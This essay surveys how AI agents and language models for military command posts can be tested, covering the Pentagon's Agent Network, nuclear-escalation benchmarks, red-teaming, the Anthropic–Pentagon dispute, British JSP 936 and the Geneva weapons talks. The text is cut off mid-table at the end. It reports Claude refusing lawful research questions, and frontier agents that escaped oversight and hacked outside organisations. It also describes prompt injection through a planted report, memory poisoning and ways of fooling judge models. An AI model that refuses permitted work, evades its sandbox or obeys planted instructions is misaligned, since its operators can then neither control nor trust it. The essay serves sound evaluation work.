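The rule against repeating a safety review "unless a material change creates new risk" is the hardest to apply to AI. An engineer can usually tell whether a new antenna or a stronger transmitter affects the safety of an ordinary jammer, but nobody can reliably tell from a list of changes whether a retrained recognition model has become more likely to mistake a light aircraft for a drone. Someone has to test the new version to find out whether it needs a review, and a short regression test after every update would do this without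 repeating the full review.

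## Testing language models and AI agents for command posts

To run a regression test, testers need to know which tasks to repeat and what counts as a correct result. Both are hard to define for an AI agent, which is a language model that has tools, memory and a goal, and chooses its own steps. An officer might ask an agent how to get fuel to a forward brigade by dawn. The agent could query a road database, read weather reports, pass part of the problem to a second agent and return three plans. If the officer made the same request the next day, the agent might use other sources and return different plans.

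The Pentagon announced a system of this kind, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, while people keep authority over targeting decisions, according to Edwards (2026) in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the chief digital and AI officer's staff will lead the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, and that predictive targeting will be among its first uses.

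The Pentagon promised that Agent Network would undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The Pentagon's AI testing manual excludes generative AI, so how well the system is tested depends largely on what the project's own team decides to measure.

### What ordinary tests take for granted

To find out what evidence could support such a promise, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones. They asked what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, sorted them into four groups, and argued that agents weaken all eight:

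| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents combine tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers know what information the system will receive | Agents choose their own sources |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems stays fixed | Agents can gain new tools and helper agents after approval |
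| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Memory changes an agent's behaviour without any new version |
| Stability | The goal stays the same | Agents reorder their priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text, which no specification fixes in advance |
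| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Agents work fast, in large numbers and in ways that are hard to follow |

The weak point in an assurance case would be the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Testers may gather sound evidence for a clear claim and still have little reason to expect the system to behave in service as it did in testing.

Specifiability means that testers can describe the system's behaviour well enough in advance to design tests. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving units around a theatre of war. It might propose sending a maintenance unit from one support area to another, or removing the unit screening the main attack an hour before it starts. Testers could put both proposals in the class "reassign a unit", try only the first and miss the danger of the second. The agent also chooses its sources,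 which adds another problem because a language model may treat text in a document as an instruction. An enemy could plant a report with a line telling the agent to ignore a particular airfield, and the file would pass any format check.

Stability can fail even if the software has not changed. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of nearby ships from one watch to the next. During the night it might infer that an unidentified contact is a fishing boat and store that guess alongside radar reports. The officer who takes over in the morning cannot tell the guess from the observations. Since the version number is the same, nothing prompts a new test. Changes in an agent's priorities are equally hard to judge from outside. It may move an objective down its list because it received new intelligence or because it misread the commander's intent, and its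 output would look the same in both cases.

Composability fails when parts that work separately don't work together. A planning agent might assign supplies, strikes and reconnaissance to three helpers. Each returns a plan that would pass its own test, but the strike starts at 4 a.m. and the fuel for it arrives at 6. Staff officers working separately on these plans would probably have noticed the clash when they talked to each other, but the agent has replaced those conversations.

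The Pentagon's promise of human control depends most on the assumption that officers can supervise AI agents. An agent that continually reallocates units can produce proposals faster than officers can review them, and the approval rate does not show whether officers are checking them. If officers approve 98 of 100 proposals, they may have caught the only two errors, or only two of ten. Testers could tell these cases apart by planting known errors, as in the combined crew test for Patriot.

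Richard and colleagues describe this problem but do not assess how to solve it. They explain that such an assessment would require experiments with people, which their documents do not cover, and a measured baseline of the agent's behaviour for judging an operator's trust. Their paper therefore cannot show whether human oversight of Agent Network would work. It also relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. Richard and colleagues reasoned from how agents work and what test methods require, and did not test an agent in a headquarters. Their eight assumptions are best used as a checklist and do not prove that a particular system is unsafe.

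### Claims that evidence could still support

The paper argues that public evidence cannot support a broad claim such as "the agents work safely in a command post". It proposes ten narrower claims about specifiability, stability and composability, which testers could support if the necessary methods mature.

The first is that the agent works in a limited role under stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already define the roads, weather and speeds each car is designed for. A military version might limit the agent to proposing fuel deliveries by road, in one region, using four named databases. The comparison with cars is imperfect, because an enemy's tricks are harder to list than types of road.

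Testers would also have to show that they can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks right. An agent might produce a good plan after opening a database it had no permission to use. Reading thousands of sequences is slow, so some researchers use a second language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, increased a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using such judges to sort cases rather than to certify a system.

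A third claim is that a simple program checks dangerous actions before they take effect, much like the run-time monitor on the X-62A. The program could block any message sent to an artillery unit without an officer's authorisation, but engineers cannot turn an instruction such as "follow the commander's intent" into a rule precise enough for it to enforce.

To test stability, testers first need to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. If an agent completes 80 per cent of its tasks before an update and 70 per cent afterwards, 50 runs of each version would often be too few to distinguish the drop from random variation. Testers would need about 300 runs of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. They would then look for the cause, for example by replaying a recorded run with one item in the agent's memory changed.

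Tests must also show that people can correct the agent. Deleting a false report from its memory is not enough if the agent has already copied the report into summaries and sent them to other agents. Testers could plant a false report, withdraw it and time how long it takes for every plan to stop relying on it. They could also keep a frozen copy of the approved system, give it some of the same inputs as the system in service and compare what the two do.

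The claims about composability require tests of the whole team of agents, including tests with deliberate faults in the messages between them. Variation between runs can hide the effects testers are looking for. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Adding an agent should reopen the team's approval, because testing the new agent alone does not show how the others will respond to it.

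Some of this evidence can come only from use, so the paper calls for each result to have an expiry condition and a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Army Cyber Command is trying a gradual approach with agents that help defend its networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that agents start with few permissions in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, people check the agents' work and retrain them, and the command plans to loosen the limits step by step.

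Eubank said none of the agents had "strayed to this point". That is encouraging, but tight limits leave an agent few chances to stray, so testers need new evidence each time the limits are loosened. They also need to check the sandbox, since agents from leading AI companies had recently escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations.

### How errors add up over many steps

An agent that is very reliable at each step can still often make a mistake in a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time would complete a 50-step task without error about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and would make at least one error in roughly four runs in ten.

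Real steps are not independent, and agents sometimes correct their own mistakes. The result depends heavily on how this happens:

| What happens over 50 steps | Runs that end without an uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| Every step independently succeeds 99 per cent of the time | About 60% |
| Nine runs in ten have no errors, and in the tenth each step fails 10 per cent of the time | About 90% |
| Success falls from 99 to 98 per cent per step in the second half | About 47% |
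| Each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and a checker repairs 80 per cent of errors | About 90% |
| The same checker also spoils one correct step in 200 | About 71% |

In the second row, steps still fail 1 per cent of the time on average, but the errors cluster in some runs. This could happen if one run in ten used an outdated map. More runs are free of errors, but each bad run has about five, and repeating a bad run with the same map would probably produce the same mistakes. Testers would have to find out what the bad runs have in common.

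The third row could describe an agent whose memory fills up with irrelevant material during a long task. A test with only ten steps would miss the decline. The last row shows why testers should measure how a checker affects work that was already correct, as well as how many errors it repairs.

A mistaken step in a background search may waste a few seconds, but a wrong grid reference may end up in a strike plan. Errors can also become more credible as they pass between agents, because a guess in the first message may appear as fact in the third. Testers therefore need to score complete runs of realistic length and record where each serious error began, who or what could have caught it, and whether it reached the commander.

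### How models answer questions about war

A single recommendation can do harm too, especially in a crisis. The think tank CSIS and the AI company Scale AI have built two sets of test questions on this subject. The first, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. It has 66,473 questions, made by varying the countries in 400 scenarios, and was used to test seven models that have all since been replaced.

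Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended force more readily than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the only options were force and no force, three of the seven models recommended force more than half the time for the United States and Britain, but none did for China, Russia or India. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when it had only those two options, but mostly chose a threat when the researchers added that as a third.

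The second set, which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, extends the first study to nuclear policy and newer models. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In the 76 about escalation, a model advises a nuclear-armed country and chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 questions by varying the country and the wording. They asked each of eight models every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

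The models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of escalation answers, but threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up between 8 per cent of answers, for ERNIE, and 23 per cent, for GLM. The same model often gave different answers to the same question:

| Model | Escalation questions with the same answer all five times | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
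|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An officer who asked DeepSeek's model only once might take a nuclear threat as its considered advice, when it would have recommended something milder on another run. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness in the answers, and a headquarters could choose one that allows less. But a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

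The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording of the scenario. On average they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The pattern also differs from the older result, in which models recommended more force when advising the United States than when advising China or Russia. The models, questions and options all changed between the two studies, so neither result reliably predicts how the next model will answer.

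These figures cannot serve as a pass mark. The questions have no correct answers, and the researchers did not put them to human experts, so nobody knows whether a general staff's rate would be lower than 23 per cent. The fixed options also limit the test. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects. An armed force could make the test more useful by asking a few dozen of its own officers the same questions and measuring how much they disagree.

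Answering a single question also differs from managing a crisis that develops over days. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Payne concludes that the taboo on nuclear weapons was no barrier to escalation, whereas Jensen and colleagues found that models nearly always avoided nuclear use. Both results may be right, because the test formats are so different.

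Deadlines reversed the ranking of the models in Payne's games. Against its rivals, Claude won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The number of games is small, and winning a simulated nuclear crisis is a poor measure of good advice. But the results suggest that testing a command-post agent without a deadline might reveal little about how it performs under time pressure.

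Neither project tested a model as an armed force would set it up, with its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues say such a system may behave differently and needs separate evaluation. Their results can help testers decide what to vary, but are not evidence for or against Agent Network.

### Red-teaming and its limits

Red-teaming means playing the enemy and trying to make the system fail. Against a team of agents, a red team might hide instructions in an intercepted document, put false information into an agent's memory, or take control of one agent and use it to mislead the rest. It can also cut a communications link or give two agents contradictory orders to test how the system performs under ordinary confusion.

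Red teams need to attack the complete system as well as its parts. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which attackers obtained unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time on its own. The experiment shows that two models that resist attack separately can be vulnerable together. The 43 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a military headquarters, because the attackers chose the combination to do harm.

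The Pentagon has been looking for ways to automate some of this work. In March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for a system that could test any developer's AI. According to *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026), the unit wanted automated attacks, simulated network failures, and comparisons of people alone, AI alone and both together. These comparisons could provide some of the evidence on human control that Richard and colleagues left for later research.

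A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks don't prove that a system is secure. If 300 attempts all fail, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of similar attempts would succeed. The attack could still work once in 200 tries. An enemy who planted 500 documents carrying it would then have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, if each had an independent chance of working. The 300 failures also don't measure the risk from methods that the red team never considered. Richard and colleagues add that red-teaming of multi-agent systems is still immature, and that even the leading AI companies have not publicly reported a standard procedure.

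### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who judges reliability

A supplier and an armed force may disagree about which uses a model is fit for, even when the model tests well. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they later failed to reconcile the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance with the Pentagon's demand that it allow any lawful use, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 3 March 2026 Hegseth used two laws to bar Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, and the company challenged the move in two courts.

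The Pentagon argued in part that Claude might be unreliable. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says the government gave evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

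Anthropic argued that the ban was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's powers, and that the law required proof of malicious intent. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic later resolved the problem of the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment.

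On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". It also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements on AI policy. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", and the majority decided that it did not require hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority thought Claude's training could restrict military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. It also found that the government had imposed the ban because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought this law, like the first, required malicious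 intent. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling, but the ban under the second law remained in force.

The appeals court asked whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, so it did not have to establish how often Claude refuses a lawful request. Testers could measure that by giving the model a large set of lawful tasks from military exercises and counting the refusals. Even at a rate of three refusals in 1,000 steps, about 14 per cent of 50-step runs would include at least one. Testers should also give the model some clearly unlawful orders and count those refusals separately, because a model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on the first test.

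Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon is well placed to judge Claude's reliability alone. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and can see faults that appear across many customers, but it does not know every mission or have all the classified data. The Pentagon knows the missions but may have little information about the training, and the officers who want the tool have a reason to overlook its faults. For missiles, the work is divided between the manufacturer, independent testers and the official who decides. The same division would suit language models, although the supplier could still decline to sell its product for some uses.

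It would help if a supplier that limits the use of its model said whether the reason was reliability or principle. If it thinks the model makes too many mistakes for a particular use, it can publish the error rate, the test conditions and the result that would make it lift the limit. The Pentagon could then dispute the figures or try to meet the standard. If the supplier objects to the use itself, the two sides have to settle the matter by contract, law or politics.

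Removing Claude also creates more work for testers. The Pentagon used it through Maven in the Iran campaign, and any replacement will make different mistakes and refuse different requests. The goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their release leaves testers little time to find these differences. Having fewer suppliers is also risky because systems built on one or two models can all fail for the same reason, as Richard and colleagues warn. If the agent that writes a plan and the agent that checks it run on the same model, the checker may miss the writer's mistakes and repair far fewer than 80 per cent of the errors.

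## British policy and the legal review of new weapons

Britain has one policy for almost every kind of AI its armed forces use, including the language models that the Pentagon's testing manual leaves out. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024, covers software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures, programs trained by reinforcement learning and tools that suggest plans to commanders. It exempts predictive text on phones and office software whose output carries little risk. A drone and a program that lists targets for an officer therefore come under the same rules, which avoids the gap in American rules between weapons and decision tools. Military lawyers separately review whether the armed forces could lawfully use a new weapon.

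### Who approves the risk

Under JSP 936, each part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Seventeen organisations have done so, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. These officers make sure that someone is responsible for each stage of a project. Every year, each organisation's board must also send a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

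Project teams rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by combining how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. The rating determines who must approve the project:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation running the project |
| Major | A body for the whole ministry, such as its investment committee |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent under secretary, or exceptionally a minister |

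The rating that counts is the risk left over when safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This could make a dangerous project look safe. Suppose a tool lists 1,000 buildings as targets, 50 of them wrongly, and its team expects officers to catch 48 of the mistakes. The rating would then be based on two wrong strikes. If hurried officers catch only half, 25 remain, but the project may already have been given a low rating and assigned a junior approver. Teams should have to measure how many errors officers catch before counting officers as a safeguard.

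JSP 936 recommends an ethics manager and an independent check for large or risky projects, but does not require either. It also does not create an outside tester with powers like those of DOT&E.

### Evidence over a system's life

A project team must define the conditions in which the AI will operate, analyse the hazards and set performance targets. It must keep one set of data for training, another for the developers' own tests and a third for a separate team that verifies the results. The tests must cover the edges of the approved operating conditions and show that the system behaves safely outside them.

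Once the system is in service, its users must monitor its performance and surroundings, and withdraw it if its behaviour becomes unacceptable. After retraining, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new. If the AI replaces soldiers or older software, the team may argue that it is at least as safe overall as what it replaces.

The policy sets no pass marks and requires monitoring only "at an appropriate rate". CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that this duty has not yet become concrete contract terms. A supplier might therefore not have to provide the records needed for monitoring.

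The ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk, but they must not use AI where the uncertainty is too great. The toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from an AI ethics guide produced with the ministry's research laboratory, so outsiders cannot easily judge these decisions.

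### Whether the ministry follows its policy

The best public evidence on compliance is the Ministry of Defence's own summary of the senior officers' first statements, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which describes the work as at a "formative stage". Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but all of them reported a shortage of qualified staff, which the summary calls the most significant challenge. It concludes that governance matches the amount of AI in use but gives no test results to support this, and the senior officers do not test or certify systems themselves.

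Neither Parliament nor the National Audit Office appears to have published an audit of compliance with JSP 936. According to the consultancy Guidehouse, the House of Commons Defence Committee noted in early 2025 that the Ministry of Defence had missed several targets in its digital strategy. The missed targets are a reason to doubt the ministry's timetables, but they do not show whether any particular AI system was tested properly.

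The Ministry of Defence is also changing how it tests equipment in general. Its *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, argues that testing should continue throughout a system's life, because some software may need updates within minutes or hours. It warns that satellites can now observe live tests and that realistic trials of advanced systems in Britain have become unaffordable. The ministry plans to combine simulation, test ranges and data from exercises and operations.

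It calls this "a shift from testing performance to coaching it". Coaching would help developers find faults sooner, but the same data cannot then serve as an independent check. If testers show developers the 40 pictures that a model got wrong, and the developers retrain the model on those pictures, a better score on them proves very little.

The funding and timetable are modest for such a large change. The Defence and Security Accelerator's *Delivering Future Advantage Through Testing and Evaluation* offered £1 million for portable test equipment and new regulatory methods. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* gives the early 2030s as the target for the wider programme, but its funding is not yet settled. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter from the Defence Secretary and senior leaders, urged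 staff to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries. AI projects may therefore reach the armed forces years before the new test facilities are ready.

The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a platform on which suppliers can test their models against military uses. The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The centre also published a handbook with templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and risks, but its legal section was unfinished when Whittaker wrote *AI and Defence*. Suppliers need that section early, because a company could spend years on a product before military lawyers find a problem with it. The ministry would then have to pay for a redesign or risk using the product unlawfully.

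### What the legal review asks

Article 36 reviews determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances", so a lawyer can approve a weapon for open sea and reject it for a crowded harbour. In Britain, serving military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in Shrivenham conduct the reviews, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016). In *Autonomous Weapons*, the government's reply to a question from a member of the House of Lords, Goldie (2022) said that the same reviews determine whether particular weapons are acceptable.

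The treaty prescribes no method, and few states publish theirs. Those that do include Britain, Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Britain gives the task to military lawyers, while Sweden uses a committee that also includes medical and technical experts. This difference matters for AI because a lawyer working alone may not notice that a test set was too easy. The United States, which is not bound by Article 36, wants its reviews of counter-drone weapons finished within ten days.

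The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so even EU members leave the review of such systems to national bodies.

Reviewers can learn a great deal about a conventional bomb from its design, such as how much explosive it carries and how accurately it falls. When a weapon has learned to recognise targets, they have to infer from tests which vehicles it will attack, because its design does not show this. If the trials took place in empty desert, reviewers have little basis for approving the weapon in a town. JSP 936 also requires an analysis of which tasks belong to people and which to the AI, partly to support legal reviews. Lawyers need this because a weapon that would be unlawful on its own may be lawful if an officer reliably checks each target.

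Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, argues that a review should help commanders understand how to use AI lawfully. On this view, an approval should do more than declare a weapon lawful. It could state, for example, that a drone may attack armoured vehicles in open country but not pickup trucks anywhere. Software that only recommends targets is a harder case because lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers it as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare". JSP 936 partly makes up for this uncertainty by requiring legal advice from the start of every AI project.

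### Trials for telling fighters from civilians

The rule of distinction requires armed forces to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, proposes testing AI against this rule with thousands of ambiguous cases, such as a convoy of identical pickup trucks of a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive in the area. Callahan, a former soldier, works for Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation and would benefit if armed forces adopted his idea. The idea is still sound, because a system that recognises tanks perfectly might do badly with pickup trucks.

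Testers first need to know the correct label for each person. Footage from a real war may never reveal who was in a truck, so testers could stage convoys with actors in assigned roles. Some might play farmers who carry rifles to guard their farms, and others might carry tools that look like weapons. The trial should also include wounded or surrendering fighters, because the law protects them even though "fighter" is the correct label.

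Suppose a tool can label a truck as military or civilian, or refer it to an officer, and produces these results:

| | Labelled military | Labelled civilian | Referred to an officer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks carrying fighters | 130 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| Civilian trucks | 16 | 664 | 120 | 800 |

Testers should report that the tool labelled 2 per cent of the civilian trucks as military, missed 10 per cent of the fighters' trucks and referred 17 per cent of all trucks. Its precision was 89 per cent, but the same error rates would give a precision of about 40 per cent on a road where only one truck in 50 carried fighters.

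A single accuracy score could hide the hardest cases. The tool correctly labelled 79 per cent of all the trucks, but its score rises to about 96 per cent if testers leave out the 170 referred trucks. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, similarly found that reported accuracy rose when evaluators excluded disputed questions.

The result should also include the officers' decisions on the referred trucks. If they wrongly judge 12 of the 120 civilian trucks referred to them to be military, the share of all civilian trucks wrongly identified rises from 2 to 3.5 per cent. Soldiers without the tool should judge the same convoys, so that reviewers can see whether the tool reduces mistakes.

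Thousands of test cases may also provide less evidence than expected if they are not independent. A run of 3,000 independent cases without a mistake would put a tool's error rate below about 0.1 per cent. But a simulator might produce 3,000 cases by changing the light and camera angle in only 30 scenes. If the tool gets either all versions of a scene right or all of them wrong, the trial has in effect tested 30 cases, and the error rate could be almost 10 per cent.

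Callahan also wants red teams to try to trick systems into breaking the laws of war, and to give operators the results as a guide to the systems' weaknesses. The results would also help reviewers set conditions, such as a ban on use where an enemy disguises military lorries as delivery vans. But the law sets no permitted error rate, so lawyers still have to decide whether a force can direct the weapon at military targets in the intended setting, and whether its safeguards are adequate.

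### Why proportionality has no accuracy score

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a military target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected concrete and direct military advantage. Callahan imagines a planning tool that recommends a strike on an enemy headquarters near a school or clinic. He would test whether the tool offers less harmful options, such as a smaller bomb, a different angle of attack or a way of disabling the headquarters without explosives.

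Scenario trials can measure several parts of this task:

- **Estimates of harm.** In an exercise where the organisers know how many people are in each building, testers can compare the tool's estimates with the true numbers.
- **Alternatives.** If specialists have found a less harmful way to achieve the same result in each of 50 scenarios, testers can count how often the tool finds it.
- **Consistency.** If the tool advises against a strike expected to kill five civilians, it should not recommend the same strike when the expected number rises to 20 and nothing else changes.
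- **Irrelevant details.** The advice should stay the same if the civilians' ethnicity changes but the number at risk does not.

A tool could pass all these tests and still accept far too many civilian deaths. For example, a tool that recommended every strike expected to kill fewer than 100 civilians might estimate harm well, find the best alternatives and be perfectly consistent. To catch this fault, testers would have to decide how many deaths are excessive, and the law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify.

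Qualified people weigh military advantage and harm to civilians differently. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give them the same relative values. It also expected commanders from different military backgrounds to disagree in close cases.

Majority opinion is not a reliable standard for scoring a tool when experts are closely divided. Suppose 20 commanders and lawyers judge 100 scenarios, agreeing unanimously on 60 and splitting 11 to 9 on the other 40. A tool that matches the majority on all 60 clear cases and half of the close ones scores 80 per cent, but nine of the 20 experts also gave each of the 20 answers counted as errors. Failures on the clear cases would be a serious warning, so testers should report those separately and use the close cases to show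 commanders where experts disagree. Whether someone is using an ambiguous truck for fighting is a different kind of question, because it has a factual answer even if the camera image does not show it.

The outcome of a strike also cannot serve as the correct answer in a test, because the law judges commanders on what they could reasonably have expected from the information available to them. The unexpected deaths of a group of civilians do not necessarily make a strike unlawful, and a strike may have been unlawful even if, by luck, it killed nobody.

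Callahan accepts that a simple accuracy score cannot test proportionality, and he leaves the final decision to a commander. But he also asks whether a system can "correctly identify" excessive harm, which assumes that testers have a correct answer. He notes that benchmark results are often expressed as percentages. A commander who sees "92 per cent on proportionality" may take it as a legal judgement, when it may show only how often the tool agreed with the people who wrote the test.

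### When a change should reopen the review

A legal review depends on the version tested and the setting of the tests. JSP 936 requires a new risk assessment when a project's scope or output changes enough to alter its risks. If the context of use changes, the ministry must also re-examine how people control the system and who is responsible for it. Callahan likewise wants armed forces to keep retesting their systems with data from exercises and operations.

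Lawyers cannot repeat a full review after every overnight update, and a correction to a spelling mistake in a menu does not call for one. They could set limits in the original review and look at the weapon again if any of these things happens:

- The weapon will attack a new type of target, or its developers widen the definition of an existing one.
- It moves to a setting outside its approved operating conditions, such as from desert to a city.
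- Its users give it more autonomy, or get less time to check its choices.
- An update raises the rate at which it mistakes civilians for fighters above an agreed limit.
- An update produces a new kind of mistake about protected people or objects, even if the total does not rise.

Regression tests after an update should therefore show the lawyers which answers changed, as well as the error rate. Suppose the retrained model still labels 16 of 800 civilian trucks as military, an error rate of 2 per cent. If the old errors were all farm trucks carrying long metal pipes and four of the new ones are clearly marked ambulances, the lawyers should reopen the review even though the rate is unchanged.

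## What the Geneva talks ask of testing

Each state carries out its own legal reviews, so it can approve a weapon without showing other countries the test results. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed for more than a decade whether autonomous weapons also need common international rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on "elements of an instrument", meaning possible contents for a future agreement. In November the parties gave the group two more years to develop them.

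### How the testing requirements shrank

The group's July 2026 draft contained several demands that testers could have used. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, summarised them in August in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). According to the paper, the draft required testing in realistic and variable environments. A weapon had to identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way, and its operation had to be traceable and explainable. The draft also prohibited using a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require.

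Much of this disappeared in the group's final week. On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft that left out a paragraph banning the manufacture of weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, records his explanation. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken duties states already had, so he cut the paragraph. A second United Nations transcript shows Chile complaining that afternoon that explainability no longer had the same standing as predictability, reliability and traceability.

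Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text, a day later, mentions none of the four and no longer refers to design and development. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but does not say which country objected to which word.

The adopted report still contains some material relevant to testers. When in den Bosch presented it to other diplomats a week later, he described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. He also listed human judgment and control, and accountability, but did not mention testing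 by name. Legal reviews were still in the text a few hours before its adoption, since Turkey referred to them in a statement that evening.

The chair said he had changed the clause on understanding because understanding is difficult to ensure. The clause therefore requires only that the effects *can* be understood, and does not specify by whom. Suppose a manufacturer's engineers correctly predict what a drone will attack in 92 of 100 trial runs, but the officers who will launch it do so in 61. The drone's owner could claim to comply because the engineers can evidently understand it, even though the officers are wrong in 39 runs.

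### What evidence would show compliance

States could restore the deleted words in the next two years, and any armed force could apply them without waiting for an agreement. Testers can measure something relevant to each:

| Requirement | Evidence a state could produce |
|---|---|
| Predictability | Officers record what they expect the weapon to attack, and testers count how often they are wrong |
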